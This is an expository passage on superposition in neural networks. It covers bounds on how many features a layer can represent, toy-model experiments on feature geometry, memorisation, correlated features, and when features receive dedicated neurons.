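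Suppose features are either on or off, and each probe's reading only has to be above some threshold exactly when its feature is on. We can rescale each probe so that it reads 1 when its own feature is active alone, so the threshold must be below 1. If k other features each add more than 1/k to the reading, together they push it above 1 and produce a false positive. The same graph argument as before shows that a table whose rank is too low must contain such a combination, or a corresponding one with negative interference. The number of neurons needed is again on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k).

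The result also holds for decoders with a bias and a ReLU, because neither can reverse the order of two readings. If a larger weighted sum never produces a smaller output, the output can separate "on" from "off" only if a threshold on the weighted sum already can. The proof covers every activation function that never decreases, but not decoders with a second layer of neurons, which Garg and colleagues leave as an open question.

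A ReLU can still reduce the *average* error a great deal. Shi and colleagues give an example in which one neuron stores two on/off features, one adding 1 to its output and the other subtracting 1. Applying ReLU to the output recovers the first feature, and applying it to the output's negative recovers the second. Both results are correct unless the two features are active together, when the neuron outputs 0 and the decoder misses both.

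If each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs, this decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance in each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for only half, however rare the features are, because it can't set to zero the negative output that the other feature causes. The example is consistent with the theorem, which requires success on every allowed input, including those with both features active.

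### Separate representation and probe vectors

The lower bound also applies to features whose probe and representation vectors differ. In the previous section's example, the probes c_i + 3q are as close to one another as the representation vectors c_i + 3p are, but each probe has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with its own feature's representation vector.

This arrangement is possible but takes many more neurons. When the starting vectors are only nearly perpendicular, the long shared parts 3p and 3q multiply every small overlap, by up to 16 in Garg and colleagues' proof. The number of neurons needed grows with the square of the required accuracy, so compensating for this takes up to 256 times as many.

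The arrangement also needs long vectors, which here have a length of √10, or about 3.2. Garg and colleagues prove that if no representation or probe vector is longer than 1, the cosine similarity between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector is at least 1 − ε. As ε approaches zero, the two directions become the same and different features become perpendicular.

The distinction matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting each feature and another for writing it back, and researchers have been unsure which set gives the feature's true direction. According to Garg and colleagues, a feature has both a representation direction and a probe direction, and the two can differ.

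### Worst-case and typical interference

The k² in these theorems comes from inputs on which k interfering features all raise or all lower a reading. On most inputs, some raise it and others lower it, so their effects partly cancel. With random directions, each active feature changes another feature's reading by about 1/√d, and the changes add up like a random walk of k steps, so the total is typically about √(k/d) rather than the worst-case k/√d.

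The coin-flip argument from the previous section makes this precise. Fix a set of k active features, all with value 1, and then draw the directions at random. The interference in the reading of an inactive feature is the sum of kd fair flips, each worth +1/d or −1/d. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k). Adding this up over all m features and setting the total equal to δ gives

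d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For a million features, 100 of them active, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is 800 × 19.1, or about 15,300 neurons. The worst-case calculation gave 2.3 million.

The formula comes from hyperdimensional computing, a field that represents each symbol by a long random vector and each set of symbols by the sum of its vectors. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) show that a number of dimensions proportional to k² is enough to decode every set of up to k symbols correctly with one draw of the vectors. They also show that a number proportional to k is enough for any one set chosen before the draw.

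The theorem of Thomas and colleagues bounds the interference only on inactive features. Vompa extends the formula to active features and to any feature values between −1 and 1 that don't depend on the directions. Vompa also ran simulations with 512 to 4,096 features, up to 24 of them active, in 64 to 512 dimensions. When failures were rare, the observed failure rates closely matched an estimate that treats the interference as normally distributed. For the example with 100 active features, assuming a normal distribution gives a requirement of about 13,100 neurons, fairly close to the formula's 15,300.

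This table compares the requirements for a million features at ε = 0.5. The bit-counting floor assumes 8 bits per neuron, and the column for one fixed set uses δ = 0.01.

| Active features k | Floor for any decoder, by counting bits | Floor for a linear decoder, every input | Random directions, one fixed set | Random directions, every input | Polynomial code, every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
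| 5 | 12 | 25 | 765 | 5,700 | 1,369 |
| 10 | 23 | 100 | 1,530 | 22,700 | 3,721 |
| 100 | 184 | 9,709 | 15,300 | 2,300,000 | 160,801 |

The first two columns of neuron counts are lower limits, which may be far below the true minimum. The other three columns give numbers of neurons known to be enough.

### What a guarantee for one fixed set means

Compressed sensing has the same two kinds of result. *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices (2010)* calls a guarantee uniform if one random matrix works for every sparse vector, and nonuniform if a random matrix works with high probability for a given sparse vector. A nonuniform guarantee doesn't imply that the same matrix works for all of them.

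The nonuniform guarantee limits the average failure rate even when one set of directions must handle many inputs, as in a trained network. Suppose the inputs come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the random directions. If each input has at most a 1% chance of failure over the draw of the directions, the expected share of inputs that fail is also at most 1%. Some choice of directions therefore reads all million features to within 0.5 on at least 99% of inputs.

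Some inputs can cause very large errors in a feature's reading. In a layer of 15,300 neurons with random feature directions, 100 active features typically change another feature's reading by about 0.08. But someone who knew the directions could choose the 100 features that overlap most with a particular inactive feature. Those overlaps would average about 0.032 and together raise the inactive feature's reading to about 3.2, far above the value of 1 that marks an active feature.

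The second factor of k comes from covering every set of active features instead of just one. There are about 10⁴⁴² sets of 100 active features. Repeating the union bound over all of them replaces the logarithm 19.1 in the formula with 1,037, because the logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k log(m/k). The formula then gives about 830,000 neurons. This is less than the 2.3 million from the coherence argument, which limits every pair of directions separately and so requires more neurons than necessary. *Mathematics of Data Science (2026)* describes a similar limitation in compressed sensing, where coherence-based guarantees cover only k up to about √d. It calls this a "square root bottleneck" and explains that nonuniform results can overcome it.

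Reading features accurately takes many more neurons, even in the typical case. The number needed grows with 1/ε², so reading to within 0.05 instead of 0.5 takes 100 times as many. For 100 active features out of a million, reading to within 0.05 takes 1.5 million neurons, more than one per feature. In a layer of 15,300 neurons, the typical error is 0.08, which is small enough to distinguish about a dozen levels between 0 and 1. Superposition therefore works better for features that are either present or absent than for features whose exact values matter.

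How close a real network comes to the typical case depends on which features occur together. *Mathematics of Data Science* notes that the non-zero entries of many natural signals don't fall at random positions, which is a reason to want guarantees that hold for every sparse signal. In language, too, related features tend to appear together. If a network gives "Christmas" and "December" similar directions, to use one of Vompa's examples, the presence of each raises the reading of the other. This helps when both are present, as they often are, but could cause an error on "Christmas in July". A network that learns its directions from data can keep harmful interference low on common combinations while having larger errors on rare ones. The formula for random directions doesn't account for this.

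## What small trained networks do with more features than dimensions

The limits so far describe the best possible arrangement of directions. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the average error, and it may never reach such an arrangement. To see which arrangements training does reach, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks, called toy models, on artificial data. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, reproduced the main results.

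### The network and its data

Each input is a list x of m feature values. A feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Otherwise its value is 0. (Elhage and colleagues write n for the number of features, m for the number of dimensions and S for 1 − p.)

The network compresses the m values into d numbers and then tries to restore them:

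h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with d rows and m columns, and column i is the representation vector a_i of feature i. The same columns serve as probe vectors, since Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. To restore feature i, the network takes the inner product of h with a_i, adds a bias b_i and sets negative results to zero. The bias can supply the average value as an estimate for a feature that the network doesn't represent, and a slightly negative bias removes small amounts of interference from the features it does represent.

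Training minimises the average over inputs of

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i, a fixed weight that makes errors on some features count more than errors on others. As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear network that is identical except that it lacks the ReLU. Neither network applies an activation function to h, so its axes have no special status, and "dimensions" is a better word than "neurons" for its d numbers.

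### Twenty features in five dimensions

The basic experiment has 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. The length of a_i is near 1 if the network represents feature i and near 0 if it drops it. Adding up the squares of the other features' projections onto a feature's direction shows whether the feature shares that direction. A total of 0 means the feature is perpendicular to all the others. If the total is 1 or more, some group of other features can produce as strong a reading as the feature itself.

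The linear network represented the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the data. The ReLU network did the same on dense data, where every feature is always active. As Elhage and colleagues made the data sparser, the ReLU network represented more than five features. The less important features shared dimensions first, in opposite pairs, where one representation vector is the exact negative of the other. On still sparser data, the most important features also shared dimensions, and other arrangements replaced the pairs. A network with 80 features in 20 dimensions, each feature 90% as important as the one before, gave essentially the same results.

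### Why sharing a dimension pays

The smallest case that shows why has two equally important features and one dimension. We can calculate the loss for each option by hand.

Suppose the network keeps one feature and drops the other. The kept feature has no error. For the dropped one, the best guess is its average value, p/2, and the expected squared error is its variance. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so the variance is p/3 − (p/2)², and dropping costs

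p/3 − p²/4

Now suppose the network stores the two features as opposites, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right, because the ReLU removes the negative reading of the inactive feature. When both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6. There are two outputs, and both features are active with probability p², so opposites cost

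p²/3

Storing two features as opposites gives a lower loss than dropping one of them whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, the loss is 0.00083 for storing the pair as opposites and 0.0160 for dropping a feature, about 19 times as much. The threshold is approximate for trained networks because they can adjust their weights. At p = 4/7, for example, weights of ±1.06 reduce the loss from storing opposites by about 3%.

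Without the ReLU, the same opposites would give exactly twice the loss of dropping a feature, even with the best bias. Other non-linear functions can also suppress interference. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses the network with an odd power, such as t³, in place of the ReLU. Cubing leaves a correct reading of 1 unchanged and shrinks an interference of 0.1 to 0.001.

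The argument extends to any number of dimensions. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) start from a network that represents d features at right angles and add one more feature, pointing in the opposite direction to an existing one. The gain is proportional to p, and the added interference is proportional to p². For rare, independent features of equal importance, a network without superposition is therefore never the best one.

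### Sudden changes between dropping and sharing

Elhage and colleagues then varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability p from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst, and averaged the results of the rest. The network either dropped the second feature, represented the two features as opposite directions in the dimension, or gave the dimension to the second feature and dropped the first. The borders between the settings that produced each outcome were mostly sharp.

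Extending the calculation above shows why. If the second feature has importance I, no greater than 1, dropping it costs I(p/3 − p²/4), and opposites cost (1 + I)p²/6. Opposites are cheaper when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

For a feature one tenth as important as its partner, the limit is p = 0.16. As p rises past that value, the weights with the lowest loss jump from (1, −1) to (1, 0). The lowest loss changes slope suddenly but doesn't jump, because the losses of the two solutions cross at that point. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice.

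In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected error of this smallest network, without the bias, for every pair of weights. He found another solution for dense data, with both weights near 0.71, so that each output is the average of the two features. When the features are equally important, the expected error is p/3 − p²/4, the same as from dropping one feature and guessing its average. McGrath also found that the best weights change gradually in some regions and jump in others, which explains a blurred patch in the experimental diagram. For some settings the error has two minima, so training can end in the worse one.

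### The fraction of a dimension that a feature takes up

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. They estimated how many features each network represented by adding up the squared lengths of its representation vectors, then divided the number of dimensions by this total to get the dimensions per feature. This ratio fell as the data became sparser, but it stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, where the network represented about 60 features as 30 pairs of opposite vectors.

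An average can hide differences between features, so they also defined a feature dimensionality for each one:

D_i = ‖a_i‖² / Σ_j (â_i · a_j)²

Here â_i is a_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature has 0. In an opposite pair, each feature's dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

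When five features are represented by unit vectors in a regular pentagon, each has an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The squares add up to 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5, so each feature takes up 1/2.5 = 2/5 of a dimension. Together, the five features take up exactly the two dimensions of the plane.

When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature in networks trained at different sparsities, the values clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular arrangement:

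| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Inner products with the other features | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 with all three | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 with both | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 with two, −0.81 with two | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | some positive, some negative | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a box-like solid whose top square is turned by 45 degrees relative to the bottom one. A network with 30 dimensions contains many groups of features arranged in shapes like this, each in a subspace perpendicular to the others, so features in different groups don't interfere.

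The signs of the inner products probably explain much of why networks keep arranging features in opposite pairs over such a wide range. When data is very sparse, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. A negative inner product then does no harm, because the ReLU sets the negative output to zero. In d dimensions, at most 2d vectors can have no positive inner products with each other, and d opposite pairs reach that limit.

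Packing features more tightly, as in the pentagon, makes some interference positive. A negative bias can remove this interference, but it also makes the network understate small feature values. If all five vectors had length 1.2 and every bias were −0.45, a lone feature at value 1 would be reconstructed as about 1 and its neighbours as 0, but a lone feature at value 0.5 would be reconstructed as only 0.27. Trained networks compromise with a small negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

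Elhage and colleagues compare the choice of arrangement to the Thomson problem of placing electrons on a sphere so that the energy of their repulsion is lowest. The pair, triangle and tetrahedron also meet the Welch bound exactly, with all overlaps of equal size. Mathematicians call such sets equiangular tight frames, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that the weights of some trained toy models resemble them.

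Regular shapes depend on the features being alike. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions, each active with probability 0.05, and got a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it, which reduced its interference. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the network stopped representing the rare feature, and the other four formed two opposite pairs.

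It isn't clear how much the shapes matter outside these experiments. Elhage and colleagues suspected that they were partly a peculiarity of the toy model, and Shi and colleagues point out that different training objectives and data produce different arrangements. The evidence that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions is much stronger than the evidence for any particular geometry.

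### Dividing a fixed capacity

Dimensionalities can't add up to more than d. Fred Zhang, a theoretical computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the main idea of a short proof in another comment on the toy-model paper. For any direction u, feature i's share is its squared projection onto u divided by the sum of all the features' squared projections onto u. The dimensionality of feature i is its share when u points along its own vector. Its largest share over all directions is called its leverage score, so its dimensionality can't exceed its leverage score. The leverage scores add up to the number of dimensions that the vectors span, which is at most d.

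*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same formula capacity and treats training as dividing a fixed total of it among features. If a little extra capacity would reduce the error more for feature A than for feature B, moving some from B to A lowers the total error. At the best division no such move can help, so a little extra capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would keep reducing the error by more than this amount until the feature's capacity reaches 1. The network drops a feature if even the first small amount of capacity would reduce the error by less.

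Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each equal increase in capacity reduces the error by less than the one before. If returns increase instead, splitting a dimension between two features is worse than giving it all to one, so every feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

To get exact formulas, Scherlis and colleagues studied a different small network, trained to compute a weighted sum of squared features. Each of its d neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results. In this network, returns diminish when the features' kurtosis is above 3. For features with an average of zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, and it rises with sparsity. If a feature is active with probability p and its values when active are spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so features share dimensions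 only if p is below 0.6. This is close to the threshold of 4/7 for two features in one dimension, even though the task is different.

Suppose a network has three neurons and six features, five of them with importance 1, and p = 0.05, which gives a kurtosis of 36. The formulas of Scherlis and colleagues then give the share of a dimension that the sixth feature gets. If its importance is also 1, it gets half a dimension, like the rest. The network drops it if its importance is below 0.09 and gives it a whole dimension if its importance is above 2.3. At a kurtosis of 3, both limits are 1, so the feature goes from no dimension to a whole one as soon as it becomes more important than the others.

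Scherlis and colleagues also worked out which arrangements use the whole budget. The features must fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, and each group must be spread evenly within its subspace, so that the squared projections have the same total in every direction there. All the shapes in the table satisfy this, and so does a single large irregular group like the one their own network forms. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues forms many small groups instead, possibly because these allow more freedom in adjusting the lengths of the vectors.

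Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, find the same kind of grouping by studying the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, the weight matrix multiplied by its transpose. They illustrate it with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair along the remaining axis. If the vectors have length 1, the triangle has an eigenvalue of 3/2 and the pair has an eigenvalue of 2, and each feature's dimensionality is 1 divided by its group's eigenvalue. The five dimensionalities add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, the number of dimensions available.

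### Far fewer features than the exponential ceiling

The budget limits the sum of the shares but not their number, so a thousand features could each take up a hundredth of a dimension in a ten-dimensional layer. For a fixed coherence, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d, so doubling d would roughly square the number of features. But in the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions only doubled the number of features, as long as there were many more features than dimensions.

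The main reason is that the exponential counts hold the number of active features, k, fixed while the total grows. In the toy model each feature has a fixed probability p, so an input contains about k = pm active features, and k grows along with m. Elhage and colleagues put this into the compressed-sensing requirement, that d must be at least on the order of k log(m/k), and got

d = Ω(m p log(1/p))

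For a given p, the number of features the network can recover is therefore at most proportional to d. The factor of proportionality is 1/(p ln(1/p)) times an unspecified constant, and it rises quickly with sparsity. Without the constant, it is about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001.

With a million features and p = 0.0001, the number of active features, k, is 100, as in the earlier case. With a billion features and the same p, k is 100,000 and the requirement is a thousand times larger, whereas it would less than double if k stayed at 100.

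Guo and colleagues measured how many features a trained toy model represents. They used 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time, and varied the network's width d. In narrow networks, the representation vectors fell into two clearly separate groups, one with lengths near zero and one with substantial lengths, even though all the features were statistically identical. The network always represented more than d features, and the number rose with d until, at a critical width, it represented all 10,000.

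Their explanation weighs two costs. A dropped feature costs roughly its variance, whatever the width. A represented feature suffers interference, which increases with the number of active features and decreases as the network gets wider. Below the critical width, representing another feature would cause more error through interference than it would remove, so the best network leaves some features out. The theory gives a critical width on the order of

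k log(m/k)

where k is now the *average* number of active features. For 10,000 features with 50 active, k ln(m/k) is 265, so a constant near 1 would put the critical width in the hundreds. The corresponding ratio is about 38 features per dimension, which is a lot of superposition but nothing like an exponential number.

This width grows roughly in proportion to k, more slowly than the worst-case bound of Garg and colleagues. The growth is slower because training minimises the average error, which can stay low even if a few rare inputs cause heavy interference.

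Differences in how often features are active reduce the count further. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, keeping the average number of active features the same, networks left out the rare ones first and needed more dimensions to represent all of them. Adding only ever rarer features could keep k fixed, and the exponential count would then apply in principle. But representing those features reduces the error least, so training is least likely to represent them.

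Training can also stop short of the best solution the weights allow. With two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best result, because single runs often got stuck. In larger networks, they saw the dimensionalities of individual features jump between values during training, and the error dropped suddenly each time. A run that ends before such a jump leaves the network with a worse arrangement.

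### When the network stores examples instead of features

Elhage and colleagues generated fresh data throughout training, so no input was repeated. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. The data had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and the network had only two dimensions to represent them. They rescaled every input to length 1.

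With few training examples, the features' representation vectors were scattered, but the examples' activation vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. The network had memorised the examples and stored them in superposition, each with its own direction. With many thousands of examples, it represented five features as a pentagon and barely represented the other 9,995.

A plane can hold many more examples than features because each input is exactly one example, whereas an input in this experiment contained ten features on average. This resembles the circle of 100 features with one active at a time. Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited precision, the network could memorise any number of examples, provided they were perpendicular to one another and equally long.

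Between the two regimes, the network did worse on new inputs as the training set grew, before improving again. This pattern, in which the error on new data falls, rises and falls again, is called double descent. In a comment on the paper, Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, tested what determines the training set size at which a network switches to features. Changing the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made no difference. Across data of very different sparsity, the switch happened once the training set contained each feature about ten times, though the pattern was less clean with more than two dimensions.

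Jermyn also found that a network can still memorise a repeated example after the switch. When one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, the network represented four features and that example, which took the place of the fifth feature. A direction in a trained network may therefore represent a memorised input, which makes it harder to count features by counting directions.

### Features that occur together

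Real features are rarely independent. In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues made some features always active together and others never active together. The network made features that occurred together perpendicular where there was room, and otherwise placed them close to each other. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, which does no harm because opposite features cancel only when both are active.

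When there were too few dimensions to keep features separate, those that occurred together merged. With three pairs of co-occurring features in two dimensions and very sparse data, the network arranged the six features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. On denser data, the members of each pair moved closer together until the network represented only their sum, as principal component analysis would.

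*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that merging features can be useful. In the extreme case where two features always have equal values, a single dimension with a weight of 0.71 for each reconstructs both perfectly. Half of each reconstructed value comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature's interference. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. It needs neither sparsity nor a ReLU, so the rule that a linear network loses at least m − d features' worth of variation applies only to features that vary independently.

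Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on text from Wikipedia. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words after common function words were removed, and a feature had the value 1 if its word appeared in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. A network that filters out interference with a ReLU needs a vector of length about 1 for every word, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. A network that relies only on correlations needs a total equal to the number of dimensions, which is 200 in the smaller model. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours the second solution.

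The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. The word "Christmas" pointed towards December and got a boost from it. In a passage that names every month, the months' contributions cancel, so "Christmas" gets no boost.

In a smaller test with twelve features correlated in a ring, the same network used both methods. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. With twelve, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

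Correlated inputs also make separately trained networks more alike. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten networks, each with 30 feature vectors in 10 dimensions, by checking whether the same pairs of features had similar overlaps in different networks. The average correlation between two networks' overlaps was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.26 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.88 when correlations linked all of them. So when features are independent, which ones interfere with each other is largely due to chance.

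## When a feature gets a neuron of its own

The toy models in the previous section couldn't show whether a feature gets its own neuron, because they applied no activation function to the d numbers in the middle. As the first section explained, we can rotate such a layer freely and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. The network's outputs stay the same, but a feature that lay along one axis before the rotation can involve every axis afterwards. It is therefore meaningless to ask whether the feature "really" has its own axis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, makes the same point about calling the axes of such a layer neurons.

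An activation function on each neuron removes this freedom. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The result now depends on whether we rotate first, so the neurons' axes differ from other directions and form a privileged basis (see the first section). A penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, known as L1 regularisation, also distinguishes the axes. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second.

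Transformer language models contain both kinds of layer. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that the MLP layers, which apply an activation function to each neuron, have a privileged basis, while the token embeddings and the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) do not.

### What favours a dedicated neuron

Rotating the code for red and blue by 45 degrees in the first section gave red the direction (0.71, 0.71) and blue (−0.71, 0.71), and lost no information. With a ReLU on each neuron, the same rotation does lose information. If both colours are active with value 1, the weighted sums are (0, 1.41), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If only blue is active, with value 2, the sums are (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU also turns into (0, 1.41), so later layers can't distinguish the two inputs. If each colour had its own neuron, the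 ReLU would change nothing, because the feature values are never negative.

Sparsity pushes the other way, because dropping rare features costs more than letting them interfere. Elhage and colleagues tested how the two pressures balance by adding a ReLU to the middle layer of their toy model:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network had five neurons and ten features, each 75% as important as the one before. For each probability p that a feature is active, 1,000 networks were trained and the one with the lowest loss was examined.

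| Probability p | Dedicated neurons | Features on the other neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features on 2 neurons | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features on 3 neurons | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features on 4 neurons | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features on 5 neurons | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 10 features on 5 neurons | 10 |

Between p = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the three most important features each kept their own neuron, and the next three shared two neurons in a kind of binary code. One of these three activated both neurons, another only the first, and the third only the second. On the sparsest data, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs.

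Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness of this network, which is that it only has to copy its input, so the middle ReLU doesn't help. When they added biases to the middle layer, training made every bias positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. They therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the ReLU. With 100 features and 40 neurons, every neuron represented a single feature on dense data. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features mostly still represented one feature each, while others became highly polysemantic.

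Many of the shared neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for a few others. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its primary feature, so someone who looked only at those activations would mistake it for a dedicated neuron.

Large networks seem to contain the same mixture. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers of language models tended to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers had dedicated neurons for high-level features.

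### Equal error with and without dedicated neurons

The experiments described so far had fewer neurons than features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) gave their networks more neurons than features. They used 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so an input had eight active features on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 feature values into 64 numbers. The network was trained to recover the original values from these 64 numbers, using a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons followed by a linear layer.

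To measure how dedicated a neuron was to a single feature, they activated each feature on its own and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, even though these networks also had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Whether a feature gets a dedicated neuron therefore depends on the code the network learns, and a network can represent a feature just as well without one.

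In the networks with many dedicated neurons, those neurons had moderately negative biases, which stop a neuron from responding to weak signals. Weak signals in this task are often false, because with eight active features compressed into 64 numbers, interference should typically shift the reading of an inactive feature by about 0.2. In one such network, the dedicated neurons didn't respond until their feature's value reached about 0.4. When the features were four times rarer, which reduced interference, the threshold was about 0.3. Some features had two dedicated neurons. The second adds another bend to the response curve rather than duplicating the first, so the output can follow the true value more closely once a feature is clearly present.

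Jermyn and colleagues then used the biases to steer training. They started every bias near −1, so low that no neuron responded to anything, and slowly shrank the biases towards zero. Once neurons began to respond, the researchers trained the networks as usual. These networks had mostly dedicated neurons at every learning rate, and their loss was about the same as before. About 65 neurons remained polysemantic, close to the input's 64 dimensions. Together, these neurons raised every output slightly in proportion to its feature's value. This operation is nearly linear, so it needs only about as many neurons as the input has dimensions.

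Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were 512, one per feature. Beyond that, the loss barely fell, and the extra neurons mostly increased the number dedicated to a single feature. The negative start slightly raised the loss at 256, 384 and 512 neurons and slightly lowered it when there were more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons, but their networks trained at a low learning rate were polysemantic even with twice as many neurons as features.

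When Jermyn and colleagues made features more frequent, dedicated neurons became rarer, the opposite of what Elhage and colleagues found. Almost none were left once an input contained about 128 active features. The results probably differ because Jermyn and colleagues' layer receives features compressed into 64 numbers. When more than about 64 features are active, the layer can't recover them exactly, and a neuron can't respond to one feature alone if the input doesn't determine whether that feature is present. So frequent features favour dedicated neurons only when the layer can tell the features apart.

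Whether the losses are equal also depends on the task. When Jermyn and colleagues trained networks to output absolute values instead, those with more dedicated neurons had a lower loss. Starting with negative biases was not always enough to produce such networks. The biases also had to shrink more slowly, perhaps because the task takes longer to learn.

### Sharing by accident

Random initial weights can also cause features to share a neuron. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues studied a network like the basic toy model, with at least as many neurons as features, an L1 penalty on the activations and no biases. They trained it on one feature at a time, always with value 1.

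Each feature starts with a small random weight on every neuron. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty reduces all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start. In a layer of d neurons, the chance that two given features start with their largest weights on the same neuron is 1/d.

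What happens next depends on the signs. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features form an opposite pair, which the final ReLU separates perfectly. Nothing in the training data then pushes them apart. Half of all collisions are of this harmless kind, so with m features the expected number of shared neurons is about

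(m²/2) × (1/d) × (1/2) = m²/(4d)

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths matched it well. Widening the layer therefore eliminates accidental sharing only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, here about 65,000. The report suggests, but does not test, a remedy that needs fewer neurons: copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise, and continuing training in the hope that each copy specialises in one feature.

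How often this happens in practice is unclear. A reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that sharing would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if they did. The objection is reasonable, because two independent features have a loss of p²/3 as an opposite pair, as shown in the previous section, and no loss with a neuron each. This creates some pressure during training to separate them. The pressure is weak for rare features, and Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features do rarely coincide. The L1 penalty is also uncommon in real networks, although *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a paper version of the work, finds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

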